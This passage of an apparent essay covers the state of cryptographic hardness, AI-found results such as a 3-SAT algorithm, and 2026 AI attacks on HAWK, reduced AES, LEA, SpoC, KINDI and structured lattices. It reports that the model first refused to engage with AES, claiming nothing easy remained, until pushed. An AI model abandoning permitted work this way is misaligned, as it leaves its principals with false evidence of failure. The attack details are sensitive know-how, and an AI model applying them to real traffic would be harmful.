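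Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would not be enough to guarantee secure cryptography. It would show that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of some NP problems. Those instances might be very rare, and there might be no known way to produce one together with its answer, as a device must when it generates a key pair. Factoring and the lattice problems might also be easy even if other NP problems are hard.

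A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ, so proving a family of ciphers secure would mean settling one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. For a single cipher of fixed size, the proof would have to show that every circuit able to recover the key is enormous. Mathematicians are a long way from that. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set a record by showing that a particular function of n bits needs about 3.1n logic gates. For 256 bits that is about 800 gates, while a proof of security for a cipher would need a bound closer to 2^128.

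The stronger known lower bounds apply to attackers who ignore the structure of what they are attacking. The 1997 limit on quantum search is one example. Victor Shoup proved another that year, showing that an attacker who only adds points on a curve and compares the results needs about 2^128 steps to break a curve the size of P-256. The proof does not cover attackers who use the points' coordinates.

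### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with everything that had been proved. He imagined a schoolteacher trying to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, the future mathematician, with a problem he couldn't solve. The scenario is much the same if a superhuman AI takes Gauss's place.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something nearly as strong holds, and Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily set problems that defeat Gauss, but doesn't know the answers either. Although these worlds differ a great deal for science and industry, none of them has one-way functions, so in all three, ciphers with short keys fail and a foreign ministry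 has to fall back on one-time pads and unconditional authentication tags.

In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. The teacher can now set a problem that Gauss cannot solve and still know the answer. Symmetric ciphers still work, and so do digital signatures, including the US standard SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. A ministry and 200 embassies could give each of their 20,100 pairs a 256-bit key, which would take up about 640 kilobytes in total. Couriers would have to deliver the keys, but the keys would not run out as one-time pads do. The ministry could no longer communicate privately with anyone it had not already shared a key with.

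It could recover a little of that ability. Ralph Merkle suggested in the 1970s that one side send many small puzzles, each containing a different key and serial number. The other side solves one at random and announces its serial number, and an eavesdropper has to solve about half of them to find the same one. If there are 2^40 puzzles and each takes 2^40 steps, the two sides do about 2^40 steps each and the eavesdropper about 2^79. But the puzzles would fill at least 35 terabytes, and the rival in the table above would do 2^79 steps in 0.6 seconds. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no scheme that treats the scrambling function as a sealed box can make the eavesdropper do much more than the square of the honest parties' work.

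In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography exists. The teacher and a favourite pupil can agree on a problem and its answer aloud in front of the class, and Gauss still can't solve it. Today's phones, websites and classified networks are all designed on the assumption that we live in this world. It requires the most unproved mathematics, so it is the world a superhuman mathematician has the best chance of ruling out. As a precaution, a state can design its most important links to stay secure in Minicrypt.

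### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI overturned a well-known belief about the hardness of a problem called 3-SAT. The problem consists of n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one named switch is in its named position. For example, a rule might require switch 4 to be on or switch 7 to be off. The task is to decide whether some setting obeys every rule. Any NP problem can be written in this form, including the search for an AES key.

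Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Researchers had found algorithms that need only about 1.3^n steps, which is still exponential. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Others then used the hypothesis to derive limits on how fast computers could solve hundreds of other problems.

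Models at two companies independently proved the exponential time hypothesis false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or word fragments. The first version of OpenAI's paper, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is dated 17 October, and the company released it nine days later. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than the paper gives, though either one refutes the hypothesis.

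OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo described the first version as completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The team wrote a clearer version before publication.

The algorithms count the switch settings that obey all the rules. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains OpenAI's method in plain language. Counting would be easy if the switches fell into separate groups unlinked by any rule, since a computer could count each group alone and multiply the results. Hard puzzles don't separate this way, so the algorithm adds a dial, T, that gradually changes which switches each rule applies to. At T = 0 the puzzle is the original, and at certain other positions it nearly separates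 into groups. The count is a polynomial in T, which is a smooth curve, so the computer can find points on the curve where counting takes little computation and use them to calculate the count at T = 0.

The example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. As the dial T turns from 0 to 1, switch 3 replaces switch 2 in the second rule, and the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, which must be on, while switches 1 and 2 have three good settings, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the slope of −2, the computer recovers the answer, 5. In a large puzzle, most of the computing work goes into finding the slopes and keeping track of the few links that remain between groups.

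The running time for n switches is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The O stands for a constant factor that the formula leaves out. If we ignore that factor, the algorithm divides the exponent n by √log n / log log n. With natural logarithms, this divisor is about 1.4 for a million switches and about 2.6 for 10^80 switches, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The divisor grows without limit, so no fixed δ works and the hypothesis is false.

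The ETH's replacement is only a little weaker. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990. In its 3-SAT form, the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it. Many of the limits that researchers had derived from the ETH also follow from the older hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

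### Asymptotic and concrete cost

The asymptotic complexity of an attack describes how the work grows as keys get longer, while its concrete complexity is the work it takes at the key sizes people use. One attack can be better than another asymptotically but worse at those sizes. For example, 2^(1000√n) grows much more slowly than 2^n, so an attack that takes 2^(1000√n) steps is faster than one that takes 2^n steps for every n above a million. At n = 256, however, the first attack takes 2^16,000 steps and the second takes 2^256.

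The new 3-SAT algorithms are an extreme case. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two methods tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated that, on puzzles with as many rules as switches, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods at about 2^33,858 rules. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to 2^420 rules, which is still more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also showed, using a simplified measure of computational work, that for puzzles in general no algorithm of the same broad type can help below about 2^6,000 switches.

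This matters little to a working cipher such as AES. A compact circuit for AES-128 has about 35,000 logic gates, and the usual translation into 3-SAT gives each gate a variable. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the new running time would be roughly 2^25,000 steps, whereas trying every key takes 2^128 trials.

Asymptotic results that favor the defender can also mislead. An improvement that cut the work of an attack by a factor of 2^40 at every key size would not change the attack's growth rate, but it would turn a 2^128 attack into a 2^88 attack, which the rival in the table could finish in about five minutes. A state choosing a cipher needs to know how much work an attack takes at the key size it will use. Growth rates help mainly by showing where a better attack might come from.

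### Attacks that followed

Researchers soon applied the new algorithms to public-key cryptography. The Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, by kjfriedo, reports that a team in Bochum published an attack on elliptic curves in late October. For a curve over b-bit numbers, the attack takes 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) steps, while earlier general attacks needed about 2^(b/2). This is consistent with Shoup's theorem, which covers only attackers who ignore the coordinates of the curve's points.

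If the hidden constant were 1, the new attack's exponent for P-256 would be about 167, worse than the old attack's 128. A group at Zhejiang University followed with a version that uses no randomness. The security engineer 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through it for P-256 and found that one stage alone takes far more work than the older attack. Better unpublished attacks may exist. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took NSA guidance in December as a sign that 256-bit curves might be broken. But int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, notes that no public paper explains how.

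Lattice problems came next. ML-KEM relies on one called learning with errors (LWE). The attacker gets a list of linear equations in some secret numbers, but every right-hand side is off by a small random amount. Without the errors, a computer could solve the equations quickly. To keep the public key short, ML-KEM uses a structured lattice, in which the equations' coefficients follow a regular pattern.

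Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive an attack on such problems from OpenAI's theorem. The attack rewrites the equations as a network of yes-or-no values, which the counting algorithm then processes. The simplest version assumes that every secret number is 0 or 1. If the errors are suitably small, the number of steps grows slightly more slowly than any exponential, but the counting algorithm starts to help only at puzzle sizes so large that Smart could give no practical crossover point. With 256 secret numbers, five bits of precision and every hidden constant set to 1, the formula gives about 2^480 steps, compared with 2^256 for trying every possible set of secrets.

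In September, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) had reached a similar kind of running time for some unstructured versions of LWE by a different method. Its analysis doesn't directly cover ML-KEM. Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices, which became public in November, is separate from these results, and its running time grows far more slowly still.

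### Decades of failed attacks as evidence

Without proofs, cryptographers have relied on experience. Very able people have tried to factor large numbers quickly since the 1970s, and to break AES since before it became a standard. Cryptographers reason that somebody would probably have found an easy method if one existed.

AI has weakened that inference by solving problems that had defeated people for just as long. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists some that matter to computer science, including a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37. Another multiplies large whole numbers, breaking a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s. People had looked for faster algorithms for both problems for decades without finding these.

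The same release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. The improvement for whole numbers was tiny, replacing the log n in the old running time with log n raised to an exponent that begins 0.9999999999999. So AI's record doesn't suggest that hard problems are generally about to become easy, though it does show that human failure to solve a problem is a less reliable sign of hardness than people had thought.

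Cryptography had warnings, such as the collapse of SIKE, before AI became good at mathematics. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts that in 2022 an attack that takes 53 hours on a laptop also broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round of NIST's post-quantum contest. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that would have broken some versions of LWE, but withdrew the claim after two researchers found an error in the algorithm's ninth step.

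Long resistance to attack is only partial evidence that a cryptosystem is secure. Robert McEliece's 1978 system, based on error-correcting codes, has one of the longest such records in public-key cryptography. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) reports a surprisingly fast way to tell its public keys from random data, more efficient than any found in the previous 48 years. The method doesn't recover keys or messages.

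To illustrate how the inference changes with some invented numbers, suppose that before anyone looked for a shortcut against some cipher, one seemed 50% likely to exist, and that people had a 90% chance of finding it if it did. After they fail, the chance that a shortcut exists drops to about 9%. If people had only a 30% chance of finding an existing shortcut, their failure lowers the chance only to 41%. If an AI that would find an existing shortcut 80% of the time then fails too, the chance falls to about 12%. Failed attempts by strong AI can therefore restore much of the confidence that AI has taken away.

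Few such attempts are on record. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), an August conference talk, describes the models' leap in ability as sudden, so most of the decades of testing behind today's ciphers came before it. The best public evidence concerns lattices. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no improvement in non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice system, and none in quantum attacks on the unstructured ones. The group counted this as meaningful support for unstructured lattices.

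Such a failure is stronger evidence if the AI tried hard and if a success would have become known. CIRG asked the AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems held and how much effort they spent. OpenAI has told its researchers to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break encryption, according to a news report that int08h quotes. A rival state is not bound by that instruction, and its AI may be better than the ones whose failures are public.

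## AI attacks on ciphers published in 2026

AI companies have published far more about the attacks that worked than about those that failed. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found two attacks. One weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, and the other improved the best attack on a shortened version of AES. Four months later, the company published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind of grid that ML-KEM and its signature counterpart ML-DSA use. Nobody can read an embassy's cables with any of these attacks, but they show how an AI attacks ciphers and which kinds fail first.

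### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK produces digital signatures, so a rival who broke it could forge the ambassador's cables but not read them. In 2022, NIST asked for more signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and by May 2026 it had narrowed the candidates to nine. HAWK was the only one that used lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its advantages were small keys and fast signing.

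HAWK relies on the same grid of points having many descriptions. On squared paper, the steps "one right" and "one up" are a tidy pair that can be combined to reach every point. The scrambled pair "five right, three up" and "three right, two up" can also reach every point. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that HAWK's private key is a tidy description of a grid, while its public key is a scrambled description of the same grid. The public key gives only the lengths of the steps and the angles between them. Finding a tidy description is easy in two dimensions, but the smaller of HAWK's two proposed sizes has 1,024 dimensions.

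A symmetry of a grid is a turn or reflection that leaves the grid looking the same, such as a quarter turn of squared paper. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already proved that an attacker who knew a symmetry of HAWK's grid beyond the obvious ones could at least halve the number of dimensions in the problem. They left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

Mythos found an attack on HAWK by examining the number system its keys are built from, and Straznickas and Weis describe the method in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK's keys are small tables of polynomials in a quantity ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ turns 3 + 2ζ + 5ζ² into 3 − 2ζ + 5ζ² and leaves the rules of arithmetic intact. Making this replacement in the private key B gives a second table, τ(B). The attacker knows neither table, but the table that converts one into the other, V = B⁻¹τ(B),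 satisfies linear equations whose coefficients all come from the public key. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new grid with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. An existing algorithm can find those vectors, and a 2025 result shows how to get from V to a working private key. Earlier attacks on this family of problems replaced ζ with 1/ζ, which doesn't work against HAWK.

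| Version | Purpose | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. Anthropic describes the attack as halving HAWK's effective key size. The dimension of the hardest sub-problem does fall by roughly half, from 452 to 257 for HAWK-512 and from 940 to 513 for HAWK-1024. But the attacker may have to solve that sub-problem many times, and the exponents in the table fall by only 28% and 37%.

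Today's computers would still be unable to break HAWK-512, but the rival imagined earlier, which could test 10^24 AES keys a second, might be able to. If that rival could use the same number of logic gates to attack HAWK-512, it would perform 2^108 gate operations in under three hours, whereas 2^150 would have taken more than a billion years. This estimate somewhat overstates the rival's ability, because it ignores the work of moving data through the very large memory that lattice attacks use.

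Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme. Doubling the key size would have restored its strength but removed most of the reason for choosing it. The attack does not work against Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising as FN-DSA.

The work took about 60 hours. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and a second copy then made it work. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

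Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed the results the next day on the blog Cryptography Engineering. He was most worried that the HAWK attack contained no fundamentally new mathematics. Its tools were all well known, but specialists had not applied them all thoroughly enough. A rival therefore doesn't need an AI with deep new insight to find similar attacks. One that is patient and widely read may be enough, and those qualities are easy to copy.

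### Seven rounds of AES

Cryptographers measure a cipher's margin of safety by attacking versions with fewer rounds. AES-128 has ten rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds take about 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps. Each extra round therefore adds far more work for the attacker than the one before it.

Mythos improved a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker first computes a huge table of the patterns that the cipher's middle rounds can produce. It then guesses part of the key, uses the guess to strip the outer rounds from real ciphertexts, and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. A match suggests the guess was right. In the earlier version, one stage had to repeat the lookup for all 256 possible values of an unknown byte. Mythos devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the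 same whatever the byte's value, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos found other ways to save time, and the attack became 200 to 800 times faster overall.

The attack still takes about 2^89 cipher operations. It also needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, so an embassy would have to encrypt that many blocks of a rival's choosing under a single key. Sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about 16 million billion years.

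Full AES-128 has ten rounds, three more than the version attacked. An 800-fold speed-up cuts the attacker's work by just under ten bits, whereas going from six rounds to seven adds about sixty. Fluri and colleagues list seven as the most AES-128 rounds that anyone has substantially attacked. The only known attack on all ten is the small shortcut from 2011. AES-256, which a cautious state would use, has fourteen rounds. Green considered the result a small step beyond work from 2013, and pointed out that the speed-up is only theoretical because nobody can run the attack.

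How Mythos reached this result bears on how much to trust an AI that reports finding nothing. At first it would not engage with the problem, and its early runs ended with messages saying AES was too well studied for anything easy to remain. The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible and so don't try, and Mythos rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it received only three substantive prompts, which told it to stop looking for simple attacks, to stick with AES instead of switching to another cipher, and to aim for hard findings. None contained any mathematics. It found the Möbius Bridge at the end of those three days and refined the attack over a few more, producing about a billion tokens in total.

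If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, the record would have been that a very capable AI had tried and failed to improve on the known attacks. Cryptographers could have counted that failure as evidence of AES's strength, but it would have been very weak evidence.

Mythos found the improved attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and they spent much of that time learning the subject. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Green expects this kind of checking to hold back research for some time, since models are better at producing results that look right than correct ones. A proof in Lean helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one that matters.

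This bottleneck would slow an intelligence agency less than it slows a university. The agency wants attacks that work on real traffic, and it can tell that one has worked when it gets readable text.

### LEA and Serpent

Some of the other attacks in Anthropic's July post improved more on earlier work, against ciphers that fewer people had studied. The Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA) is an international standard for small, low-power devices. It has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps. Mythos found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. 2^30 plaintexts take up about 17 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 14 seconds.

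Mythos found a practical way to recover the key of Serpent, a finalist in the contest that produced AES, when the cipher is reduced to 6 of its 32 rounds. Previous work had needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. Mythos's gains against the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 were less than tenfold.

Neither LEA nor Serpent is broken. LEA has 11 rounds beyond those attacked, and Serpent has 26. But a designer who had used the published record to set LEA's safety margin would have wrongly believed that 13 rounds were safe against any attacker.

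### A benchmark for breaking ciphers

Anthropic chose which successes to announce, so its post can't be used to estimate how often AI fails. CryptanalysisBench gives a better idea of the failure rate. Fluri and colleagues, from four universities and Anthropic, assembled 191 tasks, mostly from schemes that entered NIST's four public contests since 1997. In each task, an AI agent receives the scheme's source code and documentation and must write a program that defeats it. A separate computer holds the secret key and answers only the questions that the rules allow. The program must then succeed again with new keys. In tasks where random guessing would succeed half the time, it must succeed in at least 17 of 20 rounds.

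The first tier has 49 schemes that people had already broken in practice. The second has 142 schemes with no known practical attack, except for a few whose attacks run too slowly for the first tier. The agents attack most of these at full strength and in three weakened versions, with fewer rounds or shorter keys. The scores below, from July 2026, are the share of schemes each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

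| Model | First tier | Second tier, weakest version | Second tier, strongest weakened version | Second tier, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but the last column is less alarming than it looks because only two of those schemes, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design itself. Neither became a standard. Of the other 12 breaks, ten exploited a programming mistake in the sample code and two exploited a gap in the written specification.

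SpoC both encrypts a message and protects it against changes. One version skips an initial scrambling step when the message is empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that this shortcut lets an attacker compute the whole 128-bit key from two encryptions whose inputs the attacker chooses. KINDI lets two parties agree on a key. Its designers left out a time-consuming safety check because of a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof assumed that only one ciphertext could lead to a given key, but Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts could lead to the same key. The attack does not depend on any weakness in the underlying lattice problem.

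The models could have earned some of their first-tier scores from memory, since the attacks on those schemes were already published. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, is a better test because Biryukov and colleagues published an attack on its core in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public values. Six models tried this case, and four recovered the secret in at least one setting. Two of those four needed only 25 public values, while the simpler of the paper's two methods needs about 109. None of the six rediscovered the paper's stronger method.

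When the models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but run out of time to write a working program that exploited it. No model completed the attack on SIKE, although that attack has been public since 2022. More time, money or engineering skill would probably raise the scores, even without new mathematical ability. Fluri and colleagues could not include the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the tests.

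### The quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with computer-checked proofs in Lean. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that the proofs may not match every claim in the papers. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that, for very large lattices, solves certain structured-lattice problems much faster than anyone had thought possible. These problems include versions of the one behind ML-KEM.

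An unstructured lattice needs a large table of unrelated numbers. In ML-KEM, the table consists of blocks with 256 rows and 256 columns, and the 256 numbers in a block's first row determine all 65,536 numbers in the block. Each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the number that drops off the end moved to the front and its sign reversed. The new attack exploits this pattern, which most earlier attacks ignored.

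Two quantities determine the cost. The degree, n, is the size of each structured block, and the rank, k, is the number of structured components that the designer puts together. CIRG, the group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) log n),

leaving out smaller factors. Here poly(k) means an expression that grows like some fixed power of k. Using logarithms to base 2, n equals 2^(log n), so the running time is also 2^(poly(k) × (log n)²). If k stays the same, the exponent grows only with the square of log n. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial growth. It is slightly faster than any fixed power of n, but much slower than the exponential growth on which the designers had relied.

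The next table shows what this would mean for a designer if poly(k) were k² and nothing else added to the computation required. Both assumptions are only for illustration.

| | n = 256 | n = 512 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2^64 | 2^81 | 2^100 |
| k = 2 | 2^256 | 2^324 | 2^400 |
| k = 4 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,296 | 2^1,600 |

A scheme with 1,024 coordinates can use one component of 1,024 or four of 256. The two would be about equally strong against the older attacks, but the new attack would take 2^100 steps against the first and 2^1,024 against the second. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by keeping the component size, n, at 256 and increasing the number of components, k. ML-KEM's three sizes have k equal to 2, 3 and 4. Contestants in NIST's competition adopted this design largely for flexibility and speed, years before the attack existed, so it is partly luck that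 the design protects against it.

The attack needs more operations than the illustration suggests. CIRG used AI models to optimise it and estimate how many operations it would take. They found that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on assumptions that favour the attacker. For n = 256, (log n)² is 64, so if we fold all the other factors into poly(k), it must be more than 15 at the smallest size, where the illustration had 4. It would have to fall to about 2 for the attack to take 2^128 operations, which would still require a large quantum computer that nobody has. The older attacks on ML-KEM are also impractical, but they need far fewer operations than this one.

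*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists FN-DSA among the standards whose security analysis the result could affect. FN-DSA uses components of degree 512 or 1,024, so it gains strength by raising n, which is the change that helps the defender least against the new attack. Because FN-DSA is a signature scheme, a break would threaten the authenticity of cables, not their secrecy.

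According to CIRG, Anthropic failed to find a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and produced results that strengthen the theory behind these lattices. A quantum computer's new advantage therefore seems to come from the repeating pattern in the table rather than from lattices in general.

### How alarming is the lattice result?

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, argues that cryptographers took an avoidable risk when NIST chose structured lattices in 2022. He recalls asking people at the time "why dance on the ledge?" when they could have accepted larger keys in return for a problem less likely to have a clever solution. None of the answers fully convinced him.

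The usual answer to Aaronson's criticism is that browsers and phones set up billions of connections a day, and larger keys slow every one of them. The largest version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme, has a public key of about 21 kilobytes, compared with about 1.5 for ML-KEM. That difference matters for a website, but an embassy exchanging a thousand cables a day would barely notice it. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to state channels than to the web, which creates most of the demand for small keys.

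Before the paper appeared, Aaronson described the problems as no longer hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a more cautious update, which refers readers to commentary by Chris Peikert, who in 2010 helped introduce the one-component version of the problem behind ML-KEM. The main new point is that the computation required also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The danger to real systems might then depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

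Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, answered "Not yet" when asked whether the result broke the standards. The result applies to extremely large degrees. In Ryan's view, nobody using the standards has to do anything immediately, but cryptographers should reassess how strong the keys are. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) emphasises that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Otto (2026) advises readers, in the headline of *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, to pay attention without worrying.

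In *Cryptopocalypse*, Ben Recht (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the attack "a total nothing result" and the excitement around it fearmongering. Recht points out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor's discovery because no useful quantum computer exists. He also blames Anthropic for keeping the papers private after briefing experts in mid-November. Rumours grew for two weeks, until people were sharing claims that an AI company had cracked RSA outright.

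Recht is right about the present cost, and CIRG's own estimate supports him. But the essay describes the target as one particular proposed scheme, when ML-KEM is a finished standard that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use. The comparison with RSA also does little to reassure a foreign ministry, because some of its cables have to stay secret for thirty years, and a rival with superhuman AI might build a quantum computer sooner than human engineers would.

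It is harder to predict how fast the attack will improve. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, though it doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. According to press reports that Tsai collects, Anthropic said that the finding had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but also that nobody could extend the method into a practical threat. The second claim is hard to support so soon after publication, when few outsiders have had time to try. A better reason for calm is how far the attack is from being practical. The HAWK attack cut the security of the smaller proposed size by about 40 bits, and a similar improvement would make no meaningful difference to a running time above 2^1,000. To matter, an improvement would have to change the form of the running time again.

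### Does AI scrutiny make the surviving ciphers safer?

In a July post, Green drew an optimistic conclusion from the HAWK and AES results. Green argued that symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy, so more intelligence will not necessarily untangle them, and that if AI does make progress, it can also help design stronger ones. Public-key methods are more exposed. Each needs a mathematical structure with a secret shortcut for the key holder. People have found only a handful of such structures and have not studied them enough to be sure that no good attacks remain to be found.

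Green still saw an advantage in the timing. AI has become a powerful new way to test ciphers just as governments and companies are choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. Unless AI solves every hard problem that public-key methods could rely on, the problems that withstand it will deserve more trust than they do today.

Events since July fit the first part of this argument well. Within four months, researchers had published new attacks on both elliptic curves and structured lattices, all of them still impractical, and nothing that threatened full AES. The LEA result fits less well. LEA is also a messy symmetric cipher, but breaking its 13-round version went from far from feasible to taking an hour on a desktop. Mythos gained less than ten bits against AES, which had already been studied intensively for 25 years. So a cipher's messiness may matter less than how many people have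 already tried to break it and how many spare rounds its designers added. The record of AES is therefore little reassurance for a state that uses an obscure national cipher because it thinks rivals know less about it.

The timing argument holds for HAWK, which failed before anyone depended on it, but not for ML-KEM, which NIST had already made a standard in 2024. AI Frontiers adds that the replacements for RSA and elliptic curves may also be insecure. Green's conclusion depends on some good method surviving, which nobody can guarantee.

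If a cipher survives public testing by AI, its value against a rival depends on how much better the rival's AI is than the one that tested it. As an invented example, suppose that the best public AI can find flaws in 30 of 100 candidate ciphers, and the rival's AI can find flaws in those 30 and 10 others. A ministry that picked a cipher at random would have a 40% chance of choosing one that the rival can break. If public testing first removed the 30, the chance would fall to 10 in 70, or about 14%. If the rival's AI could instead break 30 of the remaining 70, the chance would be 60% before testing and 43% afterwards. Testing helps in both cases, as Green says, but it leaves the flaws that only the rival's AI can find.

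The results also go out of date. Anthropic says that in one year its models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A cipher that withstood the models of July 2026 has not been tested against those of December. Each time a stronger model appears, somebody has to pay for new tests and push the model as hard as the AES researcher did. The safeguards that kept GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 out of CryptanalysisBench make this testing harder for independent cryptographers, while a rival state that trains its own model can leave such safeguards out.

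## Whether a state would know that its cipher had been broken

Public testing protects a state only from attacks that somebody publishes. A rival whose AI finds a new attack will want to keep it secret, and the defender may go on using the broken cipher for years. Step 2 of the argument is that the defender would find out in time.

### Why reading a cable leaves no trace

The host government records everything the embassy sends. If its AI works out how to break the cipher, the government can decrypt its copy of the ambassador's cable on its own computers. The ministry still receives the original ciphertext, on time and unchanged, and no log at either end contains any trace of the decryption. A hacker who breaks into the embassy's computer, by contrast, has to run a program there, which an investigator might later find.

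Forging cables is riskier for a rival than reading them. A rival that breaks a signature scheme gains nothing until it sends a false cable, and the ambassador may then deny having written it, which could expose the break. A rival can therefore expect to exploit broken encryption for longer than a broken signature scheme.

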